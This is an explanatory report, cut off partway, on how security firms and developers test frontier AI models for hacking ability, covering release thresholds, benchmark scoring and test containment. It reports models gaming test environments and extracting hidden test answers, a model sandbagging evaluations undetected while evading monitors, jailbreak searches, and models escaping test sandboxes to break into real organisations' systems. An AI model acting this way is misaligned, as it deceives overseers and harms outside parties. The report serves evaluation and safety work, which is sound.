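# Commercial Cybersecurity Firms as Validators of Frontier AI Releases

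## What a release decision needs, and where security firms come in

Commercial cybersecurity firms now regularly assess new AI models. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to work out how much the model could help someone break into computer systems. Security firms employ people who break into systems for a living. Developers engage some of these firms to test a model before release and give others early access to it, while journalists and officials ask still others for comment. Many of the firms also sell protection against the attacks they are assessing, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

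A headline that a security company has "validated" a model's release can mean that the company measured how well the model hacks, tried and failed to get past its safeguards, or simply approved of the decision to release it.

### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An attacker typically surveys the target, finds a vulnerability (a flaw in the software or its configuration), writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take unauthorised control), gains higher privileges on the machine and then moves through the network. A model can be strong at one of these stages and weak at another. Attackers especially value zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to those who could fix them, because no patch exists yet.

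Defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A company that wants to know whether its database is secure hires people to attack it, and a working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw needs urgent repair. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that offensive and defensive tasks "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

One of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, illustrates the overlap. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes how staff gave the model the source code of a hardened operating system, one with extra protections switched on, and told it to break in. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built a working exploit that raised an ordinary user's privileges. Staff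 then asked the same model for vulnerability reports and patches, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. An attacker's session would have looked much the same until staff passed on the findings.

Apart from permission, attackers and defenders differ mainly in timing. A defender has to write the fix, test it and install it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine that the fix has not reached. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) expected the effects to be especially strong for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, because skilled attackers used to find such targets not worth the effort and automation reduces the effort needed. The same ability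 could therefore plausibly help the maker of a major browser and hurt a rural water utility.

The ability has also grown quickly. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI reported that its models' score on these challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired its in-house challenges because they were too easy to be informative.

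### The release options and the thresholds behind them

A developer can make a model generally available, restrict it to vetted users, delay it, withhold it, or withdraw it after release, as happened temporarily with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It can also combine these options, as OpenAI did with Astra.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest danger rating for its model Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a more drastic delay, a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The largest planned training run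 was still on hold. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had confirmed Astra's rating, and the company had delayed parts of the model's release while it strengthened the safeguards. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the resulting compromise, a broad release with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a limited group of testers. General release followed on September 3.

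The same model can do far more for a user in one tier than in another. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. The rate was 2.4% without Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders, and 92% with it. A sensible judgment about whether Astra is safe to release therefore has to specify who will get access and with which safeguards.

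To choose among the options, the large developers use published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains this preference by comparing ability with two alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A direct estimate of risk would be most relevant, but nobody can yet produce one reliably. Ability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk.

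As of January 2026, the six member companies' frameworks had converged on two risks: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack without human help. Amazon's threshold concerned what a "moderately skilled" attacker could do with the model, while Meta defined its threshold as an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" leave developers to use their own judgement, and that there is little agreement on what counts as best-practice security. To decide whether test scores show that a model has reached a threshold, someone at the developer therefore has to judge whether the targets were "hardened" enough and the successes "many" enough.

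OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, to rate a model's cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, but the rating does not forbid release. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and put the model on general release two days after confirming its Critical rating.

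Anthropic once worked by a similar rule and has since loosened it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was comfortably below the existing thresholds, or one that had passed them once the stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause by themselves, the least careful will set the pace. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage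 by misaligned AI and the automation of research. Anthropic now makes the overall judgement in published Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also redrafting its Preparedness Framework. A security firm's finding that a model can exploit a given browser stays true under any version of the framework, but the consequences of the finding depend on what the framework says, and the developer writes it and can change it.

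### Three questions inside "validation"

A decision to release a model raises three questions that require different evidence: how capable the model is, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the benefits of release exceed the risks.

Security firms are best placed to answer the question about capability. Testers usually run capability tests with the model's safeguards switched off, to learn the most it could do for someone who had bypassed them. They may give the model capture-the-flag challenges, have it attempt a multi-step attack on a simulated network (a cyber range), or test it on real, current software. All of these tests can mislead. Ranges often have no defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and the solution to a public challenge may have been in the model's training data.

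The second problem came up in testing Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thought the perfect score might be inflated, so it put together a new set of 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on these, and used two zero-days in the process.

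A safeguard test examines the protections on the released product. Astra's include training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller automated systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers) and action against suspicious accounts. The tester looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these protections. OpenAI had four unnamed private red-teaming organisations attack Astra's safeguards. It gave them partial ("grey-box") access, which let them see how different stages of the safeguards responded to each attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model competent enough to carry it out. None of the four organisations found one that met these criteria.

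OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations. Its in-house attackers had seen more than the outside firms, including the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The system card does not rate the jailbreaks' severity, so they may be compatible with the four outside firms finding nothing. Still, the firms' result is less reassuring given that a better-informed attacker found jailbreaks.

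In both kinds of test, finding a problem is stronger evidence than finding none. A working exploit proves that the model has the ability, and a working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, but testers who find neither may have lacked time, good tools or imagination. Neither kind of test can replace the other. An alarming capability score, obtained with the safeguards off, doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could use that ability, and a good safeguard result doesn't show how much damage would follow if the safeguards failed.

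Whether the benefits exceed the risks is a question of another sort, and much of the evidence for it lies outside any test environment. One would want to know:

- which attackers currently lack the skill that the model supplies, and what else holds them back;
- how many defenders would use it, and how fast they could install the fixes;
- what rival models already offer to anyone who asks;
- how much legitimate work the safeguards would obstruct. (OpenAI expected Astra's to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, some of it for defenders.)

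Even with all of that, someone would have to decide how much added danger to a hospital is acceptable in return for safer browsers. That is a judgement about who should bear a risk, and being skilled at breaking software doesn't give security firms any special authority to make it.

Security firms do know some of the relevant facts. Those that clean up after break-ins see how attackers actually behave, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends such incident data to developers, citing the yearly report of the security firm Mandiant. Their expertise therefore helps answer the third question, but only partly. A tester can learn something important about a model by watching it take over a database server, but will learn very little about how quickly the owners of such servers will patch them.

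### Three roles

Firms come to these questions from three positions. A contracted tester is a firm hired by a developer to test a model, usually before release. Irregular, which OpenAI describes as a lab that develops defences and evaluates AI systems, tested Astra's hacking ability in this role. An access partner gets early or privileged use of a restricted model. CrowdStrike, a large seller of security software, is an access partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for putting a restricted model to defensive use. Meserole describes Glasswing and OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, as ways to help trusted practitioners find and fix flaws sooner. That is a different job from assessing whether everyone should have the model.

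An outside commentator publicly judges a model or a release without being engaged to test it. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that coming models might reach its High level, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* quoted Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security firm ThreatAware, who said the warning showed why companies must get the security basics right. Abbott accepted the warning and added no evidence about the models, though his advice may be sound.

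| Role | Example | What the firm sees of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | Irregular (GPT-6 Astra) | A version supplied for testing, usually before release: with safeguards off for a capability test, or with safeguards on and sometimes a partial view of how they work |
| Access partner | CrowdStrike (Project Glasswing) | A restricted model at work on the firm's own defensive tasks, under the developer's terms |
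| Outside commentator | ThreatAware (OpenAI's "High" warning) | The developer's published statements, plus the public product once there is one |

One company can hold several of these roles. A firm may test one developer's model under contract, have early access to another's, and appear in the press as an independent commentator on a third. Its general reputation is therefore a poor guide to what it knows about a particular model.

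In all three roles, the firm can at most advise the developer, which makes the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's account of the Astra launch doesn't mention a veto for outside testers. One firm's finding doesn't settle the model's rating either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a sharp rise in ability but no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and made no recommendation about release. OpenAI's own experts had meanwhile supervised the model as it broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI rated it Critical.

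Anthropic has gone a little further in giving outsiders a formal role. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Since April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can therefore have the company's reasoning checked, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

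## How a contracted firm tests a model, and how to read its scores

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, used to be called Pattern Labs. Its *Publications* page lists assessments of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April, Anthropic's Claude 4 models in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Its work for OpenAI has continued through 2026. But the firm's name in a system card doesn't always mean that it ran a test. For Claude Opus 4.5, Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* reports that Anthropic used the firm's difficulty score in measuring the model's skills.

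### The terms of an engagement

Irregular wrote that OpenAI asked it how GPT-5 handled offensive security tasks, and that it answered by testing the model on its own collection of challenges. By mid-2026, Irregular routinely ran three suites of tests on a model and published an account of the results, which OpenAI summarised in its system card. The account and the system card can appear together, as when Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* came out on the day OpenAI released that model.

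Irregular and OpenAI disclosed only some of the terms of the Astra engagement. The table compares what they disclosed, in Irregular's report and the matching part of the system card, with what they left out.

| Term | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The three suites and the number of challenges in each | Most of the challenges, which Irregular keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers in training |
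| Model version | The product name | Which training checkpoint Irregular received, and how it differed from the released model |
| Safeguards | Nothing explicit for Astra; for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular tested without the safeguards used in deployment | The setting for Astra |
| Time allowed | Nothing for Astra; Irregular's general design fixes a budget of time or tokens (units of text) for each run | The size of the budget and the number of runs |
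| Payment | Nothing | Whether OpenAI paid, how much, and on what conditions |
| Right to publish | Nothing | Whether OpenAI could review, delay or stop Irregular's report |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. In the same system card, OpenAI describes tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It distinguishes a pre-release version of the model from a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, and says which version produced the main scores. It also says that SecureBio examined two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI gives none of these details for the Irregular results, even though a model trained to refuse can score badly on a hacking test by refusing the tasks.

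The missing publication terms also matter, because a developer may be able to stop an unfavourable report. If it can, the published reports are a selected sample, and nobody outside can tell how heavily selected. Irregular's accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra use identical words to thank OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". That may be ordinary courtesy to a client, but it is hard to know without the terms.

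### From a list of skills to a hidden string

Before building a test, the firm has to decide which abilities to look for. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, first published in 2024 and updated in April 2025, divides an attacker's work into five skills:

- **Reconnaissance:** gathering information about a target, from public sources or from inside its network.
- **Tool and malware development:** writing software such as a backdoor or a keystroke recorder.
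- **Execution and tool use:** operating hacking tools, or turning a system's own programs and stored passwords against it.
- **Operational security:** avoiding detection during an attack, and leaving investigators little to work with afterwards.
- **Infection vectors:** getting in, whether through a software flaw or by deceiving a person.

The taxonomy lists the setting separately from the skill. Looking for flaws in a phone is different work from looking for them in a factory's control system, though the skill has the same name, so a good result in one setting is limited evidence about another.

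Irregular left general programming, planning and orchestration out of the taxonomy because it considered none of them unique to cybersecurity. It acknowledged that weak planning often held models back and said it monitored the skill anyway. By 2026, it had a newer scoring system for whole operations that includes planning and drops malware development, which it now regards as mostly software engineering combined with other skills on the list. Irregular scores from different years may therefore be based on different definitions of hacking.

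Irregular described three types of challenge in a March 2025 account of its testing platform. In one, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. In another, it has to complete a task without alerting monitoring software. In the third, a network attack simulation, it has to explore several machines in a small artificial network and usually combine several skills to reach an objective.

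In each run, Irregular gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for using tools such as a command line. The model issues a command, receives the result and selects its next step, up to a fixed number of interactions. Irregular hides a "flag", a random string too long to guess, in the environment. The run counts as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or the model's answer.

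This rule spares the tester from judging whether an attack was good enough, but it doesn't by itself establish how the model got the flag. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran into a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. It sometimes used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. For this reason, ExploitGym, one of the public benchmarks that OpenAI ran on Astra, counts a flag only after an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

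### The SOLVE difficulty score

A count of solved challenges means little without some idea of how hard they were. Competition organisers usually label difficulty by intuition or rate challenges by how many teams solve them. Labels vary between organisers, and holding a competition for every new challenge is expensive. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, published in February 2025, describes a more structured method called Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits. An expert who already knows the solution answers a set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

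| Component | What the expert judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable the code is, how complex, how long, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many classes of bug it involves, and whether it sits in one function or emerges from several programs interacting |
| Exploit development | How difficult the core of the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much work it takes to deliver it |
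| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography, the solver needs |

Each of the four components gets a score from 0 to 10. Irregular then combines the scores with a variation of a "smooth maximum", a function whose result lies close to the largest input. An average would understate the difficulty of a challenge with ten lines of readable code and a very difficult exploit. Irregular suggests reading scores below 4 as Easy, 4 to 6.9 as Medium, 7 to 8.9 as Hard and 9 or above as Expert.

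The full SOLVE formula is in a separate specification. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026), which extends the method to whole operations, sets out its own arithmetic, and this makes the behaviour of a smooth maximum easy to see. An evaluator breaks the operation into steps and scores each step on five skills: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering. With those scores written as c₁ to c₅, the difficulty of the step is:

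step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The exponentials make the step's score depend mostly on the hardest skill. Each skill the step doesn't need still adds 1 to the sum, because e⁰ is 1, and subtracting 4 ensures that a step needing no skill scores 0. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets 3.2 overall. If both skills score 3.0, the step gets 3.7.

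The same formula then combines the n step scores, s₁ to sₙ, and the evaluator adds a fifth of the operation's planning score, P:

scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Irregular works through a ten-step exercise modelled on the techniques of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen passwords, has a difficulty score of 3.4, and all ten steps fall in the Easy band. The whole operation scores 5.4, in the Medium band, including 0.84 from planning, which itself scores 4.2. A model could pass all ten steps as isolated tasks and still be unable to carry out the attack.

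Irregular checked the original SOLVE score against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It used R², which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation a straight-line fit accounts for. SOLVE had an R² of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of teams that solved each challenge and 0.72 with the time to the first solution. SOLVE did rather well, since those two measures of difficulty had an R² of only 0.88 with each other. But Irregular chose the 16 challenges, and the competitors were people. The firm concedes that experts may score the same challenge differently, and that challenges that are hard for people may not be hard for a model.

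SOLVE also can't score a challenge that requires finding an undiscovered zero-day, because an expert can't judge how hard a flaw is to find without knowing what the flaw is. This limit became more important as models improved.

### Saturation and the benchmarks built in response

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which model is better or how much more each can do. Cybench, a widely used collection of challenges from past hacking competitions, is the usual example. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that top scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024.

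Published solutions to old competition challenges could account for some of that rise. Irregular's private challenges are less exposed to this problem, and success on the hard ones showed a similar jump, from near zero until mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Each point on that curve averages the best models at the time, and the software connecting them to their tools was also improving. The curve therefore shows what models could do with the tools then available, which is probably what a defender wants to know, but it doesn't isolate the models' own progress.

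Irregular first responded with longer tests. In CyScenarioBench, a model must carry out a whole attack in several stages, planning ahead and recovering from mistakes. In November 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model tested had solved any of the firm's new scenarios. By September 2026, Astra had solved nine out of ten at least once.

Some newer tests have become too easy even faster. OpenAI adopted SRE-Bench for Astra's system card. In this benchmark, a model has to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them when given four attempts at each, so the benchmark was nearly saturated the first time OpenAI reported a score on it.

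Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, published in June 2026, introduced a different kind of test, which uses real, current products such as phones, routers, databases and browsers, with no planted flaws. For each challenge, the firm sets the system under attack, the objective, and the configuration, which covers the model's starting access, tools and budget. In one of the harder examples, the model can reach a phone only by sending it a text message, and must gain a foothold that survives a restart. The model chooses its own method, and a hidden flag still proves success.

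Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are on a phone, so the firm installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information the browser should have withheld.

Since nobody knows in advance which flaws exist, Irregular must predict each challenge's difficulty. It considers factors such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the software, the protections in place and the number of flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then checks its predictions against models' results. The benchmark changes as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones, so Irregular warns against comparing two models unless they ran on the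 same version at the same time.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in summer 2026 that other companies, including the security company Wiz and the evaluation company Vals AI, were developing benchmarks for similar offensive operations.

David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming firm Armadin, told Axios that the field was testing "the most bare bones fundamentals" and was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater said Armadin's own AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Slater wanted tests to run longer attacks on systems like a working company's and to measure the effort or cost of each attack. Armadin sells continuous red teaming, so it gains if customers distrust fixed tests, but the objection is reasonable.

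FrontierCyber is partly realistic. An up-to-date phone with its normal protections is a real target, but a company also has staff and software watching for intruders. Irregular lists alerts, rate limits and monitoring among the features it could add to the benchmark later. Until then, an attack that would have been detected can count the same as one that would have gone unnoticed.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

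In August 2025, Irregular described how it tested GPT-5 on evasion, network exploitation and vulnerability discovery, both by scoring the model and by closely examining what it did. GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at planning and carrying out several steps in a row. But it sometimes identified the right approach and did not pursue it, either dismissing it as unlikely to work or trying a simpler idea that led nowhere. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". Its account gives this conclusion without the scores and refers readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card for the detail.

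Irregular disclosed more about Astra in September 2026. The table combines Irregular's figures with a few that appear only in OpenAI's system card. The "Atomic" challenges are Irregular's shorter, single-objective tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
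| – Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". During the tests, the model found and exploited several zero-days, including one that let an attacker with network access run commands on a widely used database server.

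The FrontierCyber bands record how hard Irregular's experts expected the challenges to be. If the bands matched what models find difficult, success would fall from one band to the next, but Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The differences for Sol are small enough to be noise, and Irregular says that capability should be read across the whole suite because single predictions can be wrong. Still, a claim that a model "can now solve Hard challenges" seems less informative than it sounds.

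Astra was much better than the earlier model at breaking in but hardly any better at staying unnoticed, at least on these tasks. This is relevant to Slater's complaint because a test without defenders measures breaking in, where Astra improved, but not evasion, where it barely did.

Sol's scores show that comparisons between reports can be misleading. In July 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. In September, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Astra scored 38% on the September version, two and a half times Sol's score on the same test. That is a large increase, and it is the one to quote. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's July score would suggest that ability had roughly quadrupled in two months.

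OpenAI's summary of the Astra tests mostly matches Irregular's account. Both give the same totals and state that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. OpenAI adds that there were only seven Elite challenges and that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. It also relays Irregular's statement that the tests ran without public internet access. OpenAI has disclosed that, on another occasion, a misconfigured Irregular environment did have that access.

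The summary leaves out the breakdown by difficulty band and Irregular's conclusion about "meaningful risk". It also mentions successful attacks on browsers without Irregular's qualification that it had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who has taken over a web page. Under ordinary settings, the attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Leaving out this qualification makes Astra look more dangerous, while another omission makes it look less so. The omissions don't look like deliberate slant, since OpenAI rated the model Critical in the same document, but a reader who wants Irregular's verdict has to read Irregular's own account.

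### What "the model failed" can mean

Language models behave partly at random, so the same model can fail a challenge on one run and solve it on the next. Suppose a firm gives a model 10 independent runs at a challenge and every one fails. If the model's true chance of success on each run is p, the probability of 10 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5% and solve:

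(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 26%. A model reported to have "failed" might therefore still succeed about one time in four, and an attacker who ran such a model 20 times would almost certainly get in. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

Now take a model whose true success rate is 5%. It fails 19 runs out of 20, and most people would call it unreliable. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 runs is:

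1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A tester who stopped after 10 runs would have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and could then truthfully report that the model didn't solve the challenge. An attacker who paid for 20 runs of the same model would have a 64% chance of getting a working attack.

Whether an attacker can use those extra runs depends on the task. Someone looking for a flaw in a database program on their own computer can keep trying in private for as long as they can afford to, but someone attacking a company's live network may be noticed on the second attempt. When attackers can retry in private, cost is more informative than the success rate. If a run costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which is cheap for a working exploit. Irregular has used a measure called Expected Cost per Success since at least December 2025, because a low success rate can look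 reassuring even when the attack is affordable.

The formula for repeated runs applies to one challenge with one success rate, and using a whole suite's average in it gives the wrong answer. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had carried a 55.9% chance on each attempt, four attempts would have solved 96%. Sol evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so more attempts at the second group would have achieved little. An average of 5% across a suite might therefore mean that the model has a small chance on every challenge, or that it reliably solves one in 20 and never solves the rest. Results for each challenge would show which is true.

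"Solved at least once" scores have the opposite weakness, because they tend to rise with the number of runs. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is such a score, since Astra had five attempts at each flaw and one full success earned full marks. Under that rule, a model with a 50% chance of full success on each attempt would be expected to score at least 97%. In Irregular's Atomic results, Sol had solved all 22 challenges at least once in July, while Astra solved only 20 of 22 in September, although its averages were as good as Sol's or better. Astra's two misses must both have been evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% in the other two categories. The misses could reflect a real weakness, different challenges or fewer runs, and readers can't tell which without knowing the number of runs.

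The same reasoning applies to the seven Elite challenges. If they are a fair sample of similarly hardened targets, Astra could fail all seven and still be able to break up to 35% of such targets under Irregular's test conditions. "No successful attacks on fully hardened targets" accurately describes the test result but is weak evidence that hardened targets are safe.

### Elicitation

All of these calculations take the test conditions as given. Elicitation is the effort, tools and attempts that a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability, and when it is weak, the success rate being measured is itself too low. If a model succeeds 5% of the time with good tools and 1% with poor ones, a tester with the poor tools will see 10 straight failures about 90% of the time. Even after a thousand runs, when the tester would know the 1% figure quite precisely, they would still underestimate what a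 better-equipped attacker could do.

One of the main parts of a test is the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, keep track of its work and try again. For its July tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular reported the success rate from whichever harness worked best, which is sensible for a test meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Developers can also help outside assessors with the harness. METR's materials on Sol include a guide for those assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

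Results from the research institute RAND suggest that elicitation can make a large difference. In an early RAND study, people who attempted hacking challenges with AI help got no statistically significant benefit from it, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with almost no guidance, and it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models were also newer, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better tools. Even so, anyone who had relied on the first study to judge what AI could do for a novice would soon have been badly misled.

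A model's score also depends on the computing power spent on each attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that performance rose by a similar amount each time this budget was multiplied by the same factor, without leveling off. A test with a small budget can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

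Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, but that result was not an upper limit on what the model could do. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser, giving it web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies working as subagents. They provided the source code and a goal but no hints. The first working exploit took 29 hours, so they would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They then found that their build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Their targets weren't the same as Irregular's, so the difference in results can't be attributed to elicitation alone. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported another success, with safeguards off, against a simulated company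 network that had no deliberate way in.

A negative result is much more useful when the tester publishes the test conditions. For example, a finding that the model did not compromise the server in 60 runs of up to 24 hours each, with safeguards off and the best of three harnesses, excludes a success rate above 5% under those conditions. Readers can also judge how far an attacker's resources might exceed the tester's. Without the conditions, they can't tell how thorough the test was.

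Even with a generous budget and good tools, a test can understate a model's ability if the model doesn't try. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that it did so unprompted in Irregular's tests. A tester who sees only failed runs would have trouble telling sandbagging from inability, and an outside firm that can't inspect the model's training or private reasoning is likely to have more trouble than the developer.

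## Keeping a test contained: the failures of 2026

Drawing out more of a model's ability in a test also increases the harm the model could do if it reached real systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests in environments Irregular built.

### Why containment is part of the tester's job

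Capability tests usually run with a model's safeguards off, so those safeguards can't stop an attack that strays outside the test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in its tests kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released products. The company said the classifiers and monitoring would have blocked the incidents.

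The tester also tells the model to attack, usually lets it choose how, and may repeat the exercise thousands of times. A model does better in each run if it keeps probing its surroundings and working around obstacles. The boundary of the test network is then the main protection for everyone outside it. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A firm that supplies the network therefore has to make sure it is closed, and a developer that hands over a model without safeguards has good reason to check that it is.

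### The incidents in Irregular's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

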